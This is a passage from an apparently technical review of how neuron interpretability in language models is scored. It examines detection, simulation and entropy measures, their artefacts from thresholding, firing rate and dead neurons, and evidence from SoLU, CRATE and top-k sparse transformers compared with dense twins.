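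Researchers report the result either as accuracy or as AUC, the probability that the judge ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 on either measure when there are equal numbers of both kinds, but about 0 in simulation. Paulo and colleagues also had people grade how well 81 descriptions fitted about 700 texts, on a four-step scale. Fuzzing agreed best with the human grades (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). The descriptions were of sparse autoencoder units, so these correlations may not hold for MLP neurons.

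High detection accuracy shows that the description distinguishes texts that activate the unit from texts that don't, though it may be wrong about which token activates it. High fuzzing accuracy with low detection accuracy suggests that the description identifies the right tokens but misses the context in which they activate the unit. Neither score uses activation strength. Paulo and colleagues justify this by pointing out that most of the variation in a very sparse unit's activation is in whether it is active at all.

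That justification fails for a GELU or SwiGLU neuron, which almost never outputs exactly zero, so detection requires choosing a cut-off above which the neuron counts as active. If the cut-off is so low that the neuron counts as active on 30 percent of tokens, nearly every 32-token text contains an active token, and there are hardly any texts where the neuron is inactive to test against.

A unit can also have a clear function and a poor score. Paulo and colleagues describe an autoencoder unit that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. Its detection score is only 0.6. For such cases they propose intervention scoring, which changes the unit's activation while the model writes and measures how much reading the altered text raises the probability a scoring model gives to a description of the effect. They compare only interventions that change the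 model's predictions by the same amount, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat itself in an easily described way. Units that did badly on fuzzing did slightly better on this measure, on average.

### Entropy

Some measures need no written description. Token entropy measures how widely a neuron spreads its activation over the vocabulary. Let p(w) be the share of the neuron's total activation that falls on word w. The entropy is then

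H = −Σ p(w) · log₂ p(w)

A neuron that fires only on "sherry" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on 16 words has 4 bits. Low entropy means that few different tokens activate the neuron, but those tokens can have unrelated meanings. A neuron that fires equally on "cat" and "mortgage" has 1 bit, while one that fires equally on 16 words for loud sounds has 4 bits, even though the second is easier to describe. A semantic version of the entropy first groups words or texts by meaning, for example with a model that maps similar texts to nearby vectors. If the grouping puts all loud sounds together, the loud-sound neuron has 0 bits and the "cat" and "mortgage" neuron still has 1 bit.

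Firing rate affects measured entropy because an entropy estimated from n activations can't exceed log₂ n. If a neuron fires ten times in the whole sample, its measured entropy is at most 3.3 bits, even if the ten texts have nothing in common. For a dense neuron with millions of activations, the limit is too high to matter in practice. A fair comparison requires drawing the same number of activations from each neuron.

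Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measure a neuron's separability, which is how much its activation distribution differs between concepts. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which grows as two distributions overlap less. When separability is high, one can tell concepts apart by how strongly the neuron fires. A neuron that fired at 10, 5 and 2 on three unrelated topics would score well, so high separability doesn't show that a neuron has a single meaning either.

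### A higher score with no weight changed

A hypothetical neuron fires at strength 10 on topic A, which makes up 0.5 percent of tokens, at strength 0.5 on another, unrelated 30 percent of tokens, and not at all on the rest. A judge who knows only the description "topic A" sees 10 active tokens in context, sampled in proportion to activation strength, and 10 silent ones.

Topic A contributes 0.005 × 10 = 0.05 to the neuron's average activation, and the faint firing contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. So on average a quarter of the 10 active examples, or 2.5, are about topic A. The judge gets those right, misses the other 7.5, and correctly rejects the 10 silent ones, for a score of 12.5 out of 20, or 0.625. If every activation below 1 is set to zero, all 10 active examples are about topic A and the score rises to 1.0, even though the neuron's weights and its response to topic A haven't changed.

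How much the score rises depends on the measure. The entropy row assumes that topic A consists of 20 equally common words and that the faint firing is spread over 3,000 other words.

| How the researcher scores the neuron | All activations | Faint ones set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, active examples drawn from the strongest only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Detection, drawn in proportion to strength | 0.625 | 1.00 |
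| Detection, drawn evenly from all active tokens | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Simulation, correlation over a very large random sample | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Token entropy (lower is more concentrated) | 10.6 bits | 4.3 bits |

This neuron's score would not improve with sparsity if researchers sampled only its top activations, but it would rise from barely above chance to perfect if they sampled evenly. Paulo and colleagues take equal numbers of examples from each tenth of the activation range, which for this neuron amounts to even sampling.

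Paulo and colleagues scored MLP neurons twice, first as they were and then counting only the k most active neurons on each token. The second set of scores was higher, but sparse autoencoder units still scored significantly higher than the neurons did either way. The choice of which activations to count therefore explains some, but not all, of the gap between dense neurons and sparse units.

### When the gain is real

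Description scores don't measure whether the faint activations mattered to the model. In the example, even the size of these activations depends on the measure, since they make up three quarters of the neuron's total activation but only 13 percent of its total squared activation. Faint activations may also matter across a whole layer even if they don't in a single neuron. If all 5,632 neurons in a layer behaved like this one, about 1,690 of them would be faintly active on a typical token. With write vectors of length 1 in unrelated directions, their contributions would add up to a vector of length about 21, compared with about 53 for the 28 strongly active neurons. The faint contributions could add up to a much longer vector if many of them pointed the same way.

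The direct test is to remove the faint activations from every neuron at once and measure how much worse the model predicts text. If it predicts as well as before, the faint activations weren't useful, and the gain in interpretability is real. The thresholded model is then simpler than the original, and "topic A" fully describes when this neuron is active.

If the researchers drop the faint activations only while scoring, and the model still uses them, the improvement is an artefact because the description fits a different model from the one in use. It is harder to judge a model that gets worse without the faint activations and recovers with further training, as in relufication. Their function may have moved to other neurons, so this neuron's score could rise while others fall, and only a score for the whole layer would reveal it. Average benchmark accuracy is also a coarse check, because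 a model can keep 99 percent of its accuracy while losing some rare piece of knowledge that depended on the faint activations.

### Rough descriptions pass when the neuron is rare

Firing rate can change a detection score even when there are no faint activations. Suppose a neuron fires on 0.5 percent of texts, all about sherry, and its description is "wine and spirits", which fits 2 percent of texts. Only a quarter of the texts that fit the description activate the neuron. But a judge who sees 10 active texts and 10 random silent ones will classify the active ones correctly and misjudge only the silent texts about other wines or spirits, which make up 1.5 percent of silent texts. The expected score is therefore 0.99.

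If a neuron instead fires on 20 percent of texts and its description fits 80 percent, the description is still four times too broad. But it now fits three quarters of the silent texts, so the judge wrongly accepts 7.5 out of 10 of them and scores 0.625. The gap between 0.99 and 0.625 comes from the firing rate alone.

Silent examples that are harder to tell apart from activating ones would reduce the problem, such as texts about port and whisky for the sherry neuron. Paulo and colleagues write that the choice of non-activating examples needs refinement. Until researchers settle how to choose them, we should expect a sparser model to get a higher detection score even if its descriptions are no more accurate.

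### Neurons that drop out of the average

A dead neuron has no active texts, so nobody can describe or score it, and it is usually left out of the average. For example, if half of a layer's 1,000 neurons score 0.9 and half score 0.6, the mean is 0.75. If sparse training kills the 500 lower-scoring neurons, the mean over live neurons rises to 0.9, even though no surviving neuron has improved. Whatever the dead neurons did is either lost or now done elsewhere in the model. Reports of a higher average should therefore also give the number of live neurons, and preferably the share of the layer's output they account for.

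Depending on the text sample, the same rarely firing unit can also count as dead in one evaluation and enter the average in another. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through an autoencoder with 131,000 units for Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15 percent of the units in a layer never fired when they cut the text into pieces of 256 tokens, but only 5 percent never fired with pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoder. With a different text collection closer to the training data, 1 percent never fired even with the shorter pieces.

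### Scores for units with random weights

A useful score should be low for units that have learned nothing. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on autoencoders with 73,728 units, trained on the residual stream halfway through Gemma 2 2B. About 160 units were active on each token. From each version they took 200 random units, leaving out any active on fewer than one token in a million. At most about 1 percent of units were this inactive, so leaving them out hardly affects the result. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each unit from up to 15 texts that strongly activated it. A separate copy then judged 50 texts that activated the unit and 50 that did not against that description.

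The paper's main comparison is between a partly random autoencoder, which scores 0.87, and a fully trained one, which scores 0.90. The small gap is weaker evidence against the score than it seems. In the partly random autoencoder, each unit's write direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can still turn by up to 37 degrees. Training can set the read weights freely, and those determine when the unit fires. A detection score depends only on when a unit fires, so there is little reason to expect it to drop much.

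A harder test fixes the read weights at random and trains only the firing thresholds and write weights, which is close to making random neurons fire rarely. About 30 percent of these units scored above 0.7. The score does separate them from trained units, but a fair number of random directions became moderately describable just from a high threshold. A likely reason is that the residual stream already places similar tokens near one another, so the tokens furthest along any direction tend to be alike. The experiment scored autoencoder units, not MLP neurons, in a single run, but it suggests a baseline that sparsified neurons should beat before their interpretability is credited to training.

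One can also randomise the language model itself. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, a 2025 paper by Heap, Lawson and colleagues that Korznikov and colleagues cite, states the result in its title. A transformer with random weights has learned no concepts, so any readability in its units must come from the text, the way a random network mixes its inputs, or the sparse method. Intervention scoring looks more discriminating. Paulo and colleagues found that its scores for a trained autoencoder differed significantly from those for a randomly initialised one and from those for a trained one with shuffled descriptions.

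### The signs of a gated neuron

The gated neurons in most current models are awkward to score with any of the methods above, because the gate value g and the second factor u can each be positive or negative. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so when g is negative, the neuron's activation is small and has the opposite sign to u.

Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present *GLUScope*, a tool that shows the strongest examples for each of the four sign combinations separately. They ran OLMo-7B-0424, an open model with public training data, on about 20 million tokens. One neuron they describe, in the last layer, has a write direction that corresponds to "again" as the next token, while both its read directions correspond to the opposite of "again".

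| Gate g | Second factor u | Activation | What the strongest examples have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive, can be large | No obvious pattern |
| Positive | Negative | Negative, can be large | Next token usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "later" (67.7% of all activations) |
| Negative | Positive | Small, negative | No obvious pattern |
| Negative | Negative | Small, positive | "Again" is the next token or a plausible one (17.34% of all activations) |

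The combination with the clearest meaning, and the only one that obviously matches what the neuron writes, produces small activations. A list of the neuron's largest positive activations would contain only examples from the top row, and a rater would probably call the neuron uninterpretable. A ReLU gate, the change that makes models sparse, would set both bottom rows to zero. That would delete this neuron's most readable behaviour, unless further training rebuilt it elsewhere. This is a single neuron chosen to demonstrate the tool, so it is weak evidence of how common the situation is.

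The sign of an activation is also partly a convention. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing both the second read direction and the write direction leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged. The reversal flips the sign of every activation, so a method that describes only positive activations would give the neuron a different description, and perhaps a different score, even though the model's outputs are the same. Scoring both signs removes that arbitrariness, though it does not separate the top row from the bottom one.

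### How well dense neurons score

Choi and colleagues applied the two-sign approach to all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has dense SwiGLU layers. The two signs of a neuron are often related. For example, one neuron has its most negative activations on texts about the Pacific Northwest and its most positive ones on phrases such as "east coast". For each sign, they used a version of GPT-4o-mini they had trained for the task to write 25 candidate descriptions from the strongest examples. They then scored the candidates with a Llama model trained to simulate activations, using 20 strongly activating texts and 5 random ones, and kept the highest-scoring one.

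On fresh texts for 100 random neurons, the winning descriptions averaged 0.61, against 0.55 for the human expert's. Both scores are far above the 0.151 that Bills and colleagues reported for GPT-2, but the models, texts and simulators differ. When Choi and colleagues replaced their trained simulator with a larger, prompted Llama model, the same neurons scored 0.38 with the automatic descriptions and 0.34 with the human ones. Changing the simulator lowered the average for automatic descriptions by 0.23, about four times the original gap between automatic and human descriptions. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator can learn links between descriptions and activations that a person would not see. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) likewise attributes most of the variance in such scores to pipeline choices.

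Dense neurons can therefore be interpretable. Scores in some layers clustered at high and low values, which suggests that these layers contain both describable and obscure neurons. But 20 of the 25 test texts came from the top of the activation range, where the invented neuron above would look perfect. Choi and colleagues found neurons with descriptions about the Bible that were active on unrelated examples, and noted that the neurons most responsible for a given output often had activations below the range their descriptions cover.

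Sparse units are often scored differently from MLP neurons. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier pipelines look only at the strongest activations, and describes this as sensible for MLP neurons because their other activations are noisy. For transcoder units, it samples the whole range instead. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (Bai and Ma, 2024) mentions that Anthropic also adapted OpenAI's simulation score for sparse activations. An accuracy of 0.9 for a sparse unit can't be compared directly with a correlation of 0.61 for a Llama neuron, since guessing yields an accuracy of 0.5 but a correlation of 0. A comparison between a sparse model and its dense twin needs to use the same procedure for both, and ideally also score the dense twin with its weak activations removed.

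## Models trained with activation functions meant to concentrate features

Between 2022 and 2024, three research groups changed a language model's activation function in the hope that each feature would be represented by one neuron, or at most a few. None tried to skip computation, but they trained models with the new function and compared the neurons' scores with those of neurons in ordinary models. The results therefore show what can happen to neuron scores when training favours concentrated activations.

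### SoLU: neurons that compete

Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, replaced GELU with a function they call the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. GELU multiplies each pre-activation by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that neuron. SoLU multiplies it by the neuron's share of a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(z)ᵢ = zᵢ · exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

SoLU's softmax shares add up to 1, so a strong neuron reduces the others' shares. In a layer of four neurons, pre-activations of (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (2, 0, 2, 0), because the two strong neurons get nearly half each. A single strong neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost unchanged, while (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, shrinks to a quarter of that length. So a feature with its own neuron passes through the layer nearly intact, and a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses most of its strength. This creates an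 incentive during training to align features with neurons.

SoLU is only approximately sparse. Its softmax values are never exactly zero, so no neuron can be skipped, and computing them adds less than 1 percent to training time. As with top-k activation, a neuron's output also depends on the other neurons in its layer. In the four-neuron layer, a neuron with a pre-activation of 4 outputs 3.8 when the others are at zero, but only 0.07 when one of them is at 8.

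Models that used SoLU alone predicted text only about as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts this loss, because SoLU discourages features from sharing neurons without adding neurons.

The researchers then added a LayerNorm directly after the SoLU, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation. At first they thought of it as a fix for the scale of the activations, since SoLU can make them very small. In a layer of 4,096 neurons where all the others are at zero, a neuron with a pre-activation of 4 gets a 1.3 percent share and outputs 0.05. With the LayerNorm, the drop in performance disappeared. Across models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, a SoLU model performed as well as an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size.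 In most cases the loss changed by at most 0.01, against total losses between 1.6 and 3. Scores on other tasks were similar too, though the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at the trivia benchmark TriviaQA.

These ordinary models are unusually good dense baselines because they match the SoLU models in width, depth, hyperparameters and, once the LayerNorm is added, loss.

### The blinded ratings

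Three of the researchers rated the neurons by eye. For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, in which the neuron fired strongly, with tokens shaded red according to activation strength. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase relating to music, explained at least 80 percent of the strongest firings.

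The sample contained 60 random neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from its twin at each of five sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers). Another 60 came from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU, for a total of 660. The raters were not told which model a neuron came from, although they may have been able to guess from SoLU's more concentrated shading.

In models with 1 to 40 layers, the raters marked about 35 percent of the ordinary neurons and about 60 percent of the SoLU neurons as interpretable. At 64 layers, they marked 33 and 42 percent. With 60 neurons per model, the gap between two models has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The results from the four smaller sizes together leave little doubt that the raters saw a real difference. The 9-point gain at 64 layers could be due to chance, but it is also barely consistent with a true gain of 25 points.

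Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater can't recognise in two minutes. That would fit OpenAI's finding a year later that its automatic descriptions worked poorly for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. But if large models were just harder to read, the score of the ordinary 64-layer model should have dropped as well, and it hardly did. Elhage and colleagues also suggest that something about deep models, or about how they train, weakens SoLU's effect, which the ratings can't confirm or rule out.

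Some of the 25-point gain may come from the LayerNorm, since the 16-layer model with only the LayerNorm scored about halfway between the SoLU model and the ordinary one. The gain also varied by rater. One rater found about 20 percent of ordinary neurons and 60 percent of SoLU neurons interpretable, while the other two found 40 percent and 60 percent. When the raters compared notes, it seemed that the first rater had been less willing to ignore small activations. SoLU shrinks small activations before a rater sees them, so part of the gain resembles the effect of a threshold.

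After publication, the researchers added a note saying that further experiments had made them less optimistic that a neuron with one meaning when it fires strongly usually has one meaning throughout its range, at least in models optimised to have clean strong activations. They now think the rating is probably not a good guide for comparing architectures. The published ratings are still valid, but only as evidence about each neuron's strongest activations.

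The less formal evidence is consistent with the ratings. In a one-layer SoLU model, one neuron appears to fire precisely on base64, a way of writing data as strings of mixed-case letters and digits. A neuron in a one-layer model only raises or lowers the probability of each next token, and the weights show by how much, leaving LayerNorm aside. The base64 neuron raises the probability of tokens found in random mixed-case strings and lowers that of common English words, which supports this interpretation.

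In larger models, three early neurons respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, but not in English. A middle-layer neuron appears to fire on numbers only when they count people. The researchers had made almost no progress on early MLP layers in ordinary models despite a lot of effort. However, they picked these examples by hand and weren't very confident in most of their theories about single neurons.

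### What the LayerNorm may hide

The LayerNorm that rescued performance also gives features a place to hide. Consider a four-neuron layer in which feature A uses neurons 2 and 3 together, while feature B has neuron 1 to itself. The raters read the activations before the LayerNorm, and the rest of the model receives them after it. (The last column leaves out any learned rescaling.)

| What is present | Pre-activations | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
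|---|---|---|---|
| A, weakly | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.37, 0.37, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| A, strongly | (0, 4, 4, 0) | (0, 1.96, 1.96, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| A, weakly, with B | (6, 1, 1, 0) | (5.9, 0.007, 0.007, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |

The first two rows look very different to a rater, but the rest of the model receives the same vector in both, because SoLU shrinks the weak version of A and the LayerNorm scales it back up. In the third row, B gets almost all of the softmax weight, and neurons 2 and 3 can't be distinguished from neuron 4, which is inactive. A therefore affects the rest of the model only when B is absent.

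Elhage and colleagues fear that SoLU sorts features into two tiers. In their account, features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present. Features spread over many neurons matter mainly on tokens where no aligned feature is active, and the LayerNorm then restores them to full size.

*Softmax Linear Units* also notes that the LayerNorm cancels the softmax's denominator, because dividing every activation by the same number doesn't change the LayerNorm's output. A model that applied the LayerNorm to z·exp(z) would behave identically. The denominator therefore makes the activations that people read look sparse without affecting the model's behavior. The steep exponential does affect it, giving a pre-activation of 4 about 80 times the output of a pre-activation of 1.

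The researchers looked for hidden features by collecting examples at many activation levels for a variety of neurons, both before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more of the examples taken after the LayerNorm failed to fit the apparent meaning, especially among the weak activations. One researcher then looked more closely at a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", particularly as adjectives for body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description, and found that weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated after the LayerNorm than before it.

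He knew which examples came from which side, and he checked only one neuron. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because the result counts against the group's own design but supports the superposition hypothesis, which the group found plausible. Elhage and colleagues call the exercise informal, though they considered the effect too striking to be an accident.

The SoLU researchers warn that many features outside the neurons' clean strong activations may be essential to the model's predictions and harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could miss these features entirely and believe they understood the layer. The researchers still consider SoLU an improvement because it lets people understand many features that they couldn't before.

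It is unclear how much the hidden features contribute to the recovered performance. The group claims only that they explain at least part of it, and some may come from easier training instead. Removing the weak activations after the LayerNorm would test this directly. In the blog post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a reader of the paper wonders which features get their own neurons, and would trust the method more if they were the most common or important ones. The superposition hypothesis gives some reason to expect this for important features, but the ratings didn't test it.

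Exact zeros would prevent features from being hidden in the zeroed activations, because once a ReLU or top-k layer sets an activation to zero, no later rescaling can recover how close the neuron came to firing. But features can still be hidden in weak activations that remain nonzero.

### OpenAI's sparse activation function

In a 2023 OpenAI project, GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2. The project's summary lists three ways to raise explanation scores: revising descriptions after looking for counterexamples, using a stronger model to write them, and training the model under study with a different activation function. According to the paper's credits, Gabriel Goh suggested a sparse activation function and Jeff Wu ran the activation function experiments.

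The summary reports that scores improved but doesn't give the sparsity level, the size of the gain or the effect on the model's loss, so the result is weak evidence that sparsity helps. Scores had room to improve, since only about 0.3 percent of GPT-2's neurons, just over 1,000, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting.

Later work at OpenAI made the weights sparse instead. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes ordinary training as leaving a dense web of connections that nobody can easily decipher. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that the resulting models contain circuits made of individual neurons and attention channels, often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. But these models are extremely expensive to train and run, and the OpenAI team thinks it unlikely that anyone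 will pretrain frontier models this way. SoLU's designers had insisted on matching an ordinary model's performance because they doubted that companies would sacrifice much of it for interpretability.

### CRATE: better scores from denser activations

CRATE (short for Coding RAte TransformEr) is a transformer-like model whose layers imitate the steps of an optimisation algorithm. Bai and Ma trained versions with 1 to 12 layers to predict text, along with GPT-2 models of the same depth and MLP width. In place of the MLP, each layer has a short sparse-coding routine with a single matrix D for both reading and writing. Let x be the normalised residual vector that enters the routine. The layer computes its activations in two steps:

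a₁ = ReLU(η·Dᵀx − ηλ)

a₂ = ReLU(a₁ + η·Dᵀ(x − D·a₁) − ηλ)

Both η and λ are 0.1. In the first step, a neuron activates only if the match between x and its column of D exceeds a small threshold. D·a₁ is the part of x that the active neurons account for, so in the second step each neuron responds to the remainder. Neurons with similar columns therefore suppress one another, which gives CRATE a form of competition too.

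Bai and Ma scored the neurons by simulation, using two small language models. Mistral-7B wrote a description of each neuron, and Llama-2-7B predicted the neuron's activations from that description. They used OpenAI's top-and-random and random-only methods, plus Anthropic's variant, which samples the whole activation range in excerpts of only 8 tokens. The table gives average correlations multiplied by 100, with CRATE first in each pair.

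| Layers | Top-and-random | Random-only | Anthropic's variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

GPT-2 scores higher than CRATE on every measure with one layer, and CRATE scores higher on every measure with two or more. But all the scores are low. A correlation of 0.1 means that the simulated activations account for about 1 percent of the variation in the real ones. This is probably partly because small models wrote the descriptions and simulated the activations. For example, the text that activates one CRATE neuron most strongly suggests that it fires on "overexpression" in articles about genes, but its description also mentions carbohydrate metabolism and cancer cells.

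CRATE's lead can also depend on the simulator. When Bai and Ma switched to a 70-billion-parameter simulator for the top-and-random scores, CRATE's average lead shrank from 3.4 points to almost nothing in the two-layer models and from 4.6 points to 1.6 in the three-layer models, but barely changed in the six-layer models. They conclude that simulator size makes no essential difference, which holds for the six-layer models but is hard to accept for the two-layer ones.

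CRATE's designers built it for sparse coding, but its activations are denser than GPT-2's. Bai and Ma explain that the two models' activations encode different things. A GPT-2 layer adds its output to the residual stream, so its neurons only have to encode a change to that stream. In CRATE, the output D·a₂ replaces the stream, so the neurons also have to encode everything that earlier layers wrote. Any k write vectors span at most k dimensions, and the residual stream has 768 in the larger models, so a handful of active neurons would lose most of what came before. The comparison CRATE's designers have in mind is with GPT-2's residual stream, which isn't sparse at all, and by that comparison CRATE is the sparser model.

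The relevant sparsity here is that of the scored neurons, however, and CRATE's fire more often than GPT-2's, so rarer firing can't explain its better scores. Some of the improvement may even come from denser firing, which gives the simulator more to predict. The random-only method uses just five random excerpts of 64 tokens, and Bai and Ma had to leave out neurons of the 12-layer GPT-2 that were silent on all of them. Other GPT-2 neurons may have fired on only one or two of the 320 tokens, which leaves very little to predict. Consistent with this, CRATE's lead in the 12-layer models is largest on the random-only method and smallest on Anthropic's variant, which favours sparse activations. The paper interprets the random-only gap differently, as a sign that CRATE neurons are better at staying silent on irrelevant text. Both explanations could be true, and scoring both models on many more random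 tokens would help to separate them.

CRATE also differs from GPT-2 in too many ways to tell what caused the better scores. Its attention layers use one matrix where GPT-2 has three, it has about a third fewer parameters at 12 layers, and it predicts text worse. At three layers, CRATE's loss was 3.46 and GPT-2's was 3.11, a gap about 35 times as large as the typical difference between SoLU models and their twins.

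Bai and Ma tried to rule out two of these explanations. Parameter count is an unlikely cause, because a 12-layer CRATE has about as many parameters as a 6-layer GPT-2 and still scores higher on all three measures. To test whether worse prediction raises the scores, they compared the fully trained 12-layer CRATE with a checkpoint from halfway through training. The checkpoint scored lower, so the unfinished model was not easier to describe. But this is only weak evidence about a fully trained model that permanently leaves out some features, which is how an L1 penalty may make neurons clearer in toy models.

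Bai and Ma also trained sparse autoencoders on the models with one to three layers, using 16 times as many units as the layer has neurons. The autoencoder units for GPT-2 were nearly 99 percent sparse. These units scored about the same as GPT-2's own neurons and below CRATE's neurons on OpenAI's two methods, but above both on Anthropic's variant. Bai and Ma attribute the weak result on OpenAI's methods to the units' extreme sparsity, which suits short excerpts better than long ones. The ranking of autoencoder units, GPT-2 neurons and CRATE neurons therefore depends on whether the scoring method favours rare activations.

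Autoencoders trained on CRATE lowered the top-and-random score by an average of 1.7 points per layer, while those trained on GPT-2 raised it by 1.1. The paper takes this as a sign that CRATE's neurons were already closer to the best available description of the layer. But autoencoders raised Anthropic's variant of the score by 5.8 points per layer for CRATE and 6.4 for GPT-2, so by that measure CRATE's neurons had almost as much room for improvement as GPT-2's.

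## Top-k and wide sparse models compared with dense twins

CRATE differs from GPT-2 in so many ways that its scores don't isolate the effect of sparsity. Three later projects made smaller changes to a standard transformer and trained dense models for comparison. All three also varied layer width, so their results provide evidence about whether having few active units is enough to make neurons interpretable or whether a layer also needs many units to choose from.

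### A wide layer with eight active neurons

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Every model has five layers and a residual vector of 256 numbers. The models differ only in the width of the MLP, which ranges from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer, and in k, the number of neurons that may fire on a token, which is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. All use ReLU, start from the same random seed and see the same 4.9 billion tokens in the same order.

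The researchers then scored four of the models by detection. They drew 100 random neurons from each model, and GPT-4o-mini described each neuron based on the texts that activate it most. Using only that description, GPT-4o-mini sorted 20 held-out texts into those that activate the neuron and those that don't, with 10 of each. The score is the average accuracy over the 100 neurons, and guessing gives 0.5.

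| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Detection accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense | 256 | None | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense twin with matching loss | 1,024 | None | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense twin with matching width | 8,192 | None | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model's interval is well clear of the others, so the choice of sampled neurons doesn't explain the gap. The researchers trained each model only once, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the gain comes from sparsity and not from width. That is fair at 8,192 neurons, where the limit of eight active neurons adds 0.20, but width seems to help too, since going from 256 to 8,192 dense neurons adds 0.10.

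Some of the 0.20 may come from the test, because the researchers drew the 10 active texts in proportion to activation strength, and faint activations can lower the dense neurons' scores. They don't report scoring the wide dense model with only its eight strongest neurons per token counted as active, which would have estimated this effect. The "dense" models also keep their ReLU, so they already have some exact zeros. The 1,024-neuron twin is close to the plain ReLU model that an engineer optimizing for speed might start from, and its neurons score only 0.105 above guessing.

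Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons of the sparse model, four from each layer, and found a specific concept for every one. Some neurons keep their theme at weaker activations. One in the third layer fires most on "lesson", as in "learned a hard lesson", and at a tenth of its peak it fires on "learned that" and "learned her lesson". Another, in the fourth layer, fires on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "they saw something they had never seen before:", but at a tenth of its peak it fires on "that" in "she heard that" and "It" at the start of a sentence about a foolish act. The SoLU researchers saw the same fading of meaning below the strongest activations, and it can occur even with an exact limit of eight active neurons.

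### The narrow sparse models that nobody scored

Someone who wants speed would keep the usual 1,024 neurons and make k small. Korznikov and colleagues trained four such models, but neither the paper nor its appendices give their interpretability scores. If width and sparsity contribute independently, the 1,024-neuron model with k = 8 should score about 0.80. If sparsity helps only when the layer has enough neurons, the model might score little better than its dense twin, which scored 0.605. The researchers describe all 35 models as public, so these four could be scored without any new training.

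They do report how well all 35 models predict text. If M is the width as a multiple of 256, the validation loss is close to

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · k^(−0.015)

This formula accounts for 94 percent of the variation between the models. Cutting k from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide reverses that increase. Cutting the width from 8,192 to 1,024 raises the loss by about 8 percent. So a layer can be very sparse with little loss in quality if it is also made wider.

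However, widening a sparse model adds arithmetic. By the operation count from You and colleagues, the sparse model with 8,192 neurons does about four times as much MLP arithmetic per token as the 1,024-neuron dense twin that predicts text equally well. A sparse model with 1,024 neurons would do about half as much as that twin. The only sparse model with a score is therefore slower than the dense model it matches, and the sparse models that would be faster have no scores.

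Some neurons in very wide layers also die. In the scored model, 3.5 percent of neurons are dead, too few to change its average score much. With 16,384 neurons and k = 8, 22.9 percent are dead, even though training reinitialised any neuron that had almost stopped firing. Korznikov and colleagues chose the scored model because it was the sparsest with an acceptable number of dead neurons.

### Squeezing 8,192 neurons into 1,024

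The same researchers tested what happens to single-meaning neurons when a layer shrinks. They trained a student MLP to reproduce the outputs of the sparse model's middle layer, the teacher, from the same inputs, but not to predict text. The student has 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many as the teacher, and no limit on how many may fire. Its normalised error was 0.078, where 0 is a perfect copy.

To see where each teacher neuron went, they averaged each student neuron's activation over the tokens on which the teacher neuron fires, then divided by the total to get the share of the teacher neuron's "mass" in each student neuron. About 20 student neurons hold 80 percent of it. In reverse, a student neuron draws 80 percent of its mass from about 150 teacher neurons. These figures are consistent because the student has an eighth as many neurons, so each would on average draw on about 20 × 8 = 160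 teacher neurons.

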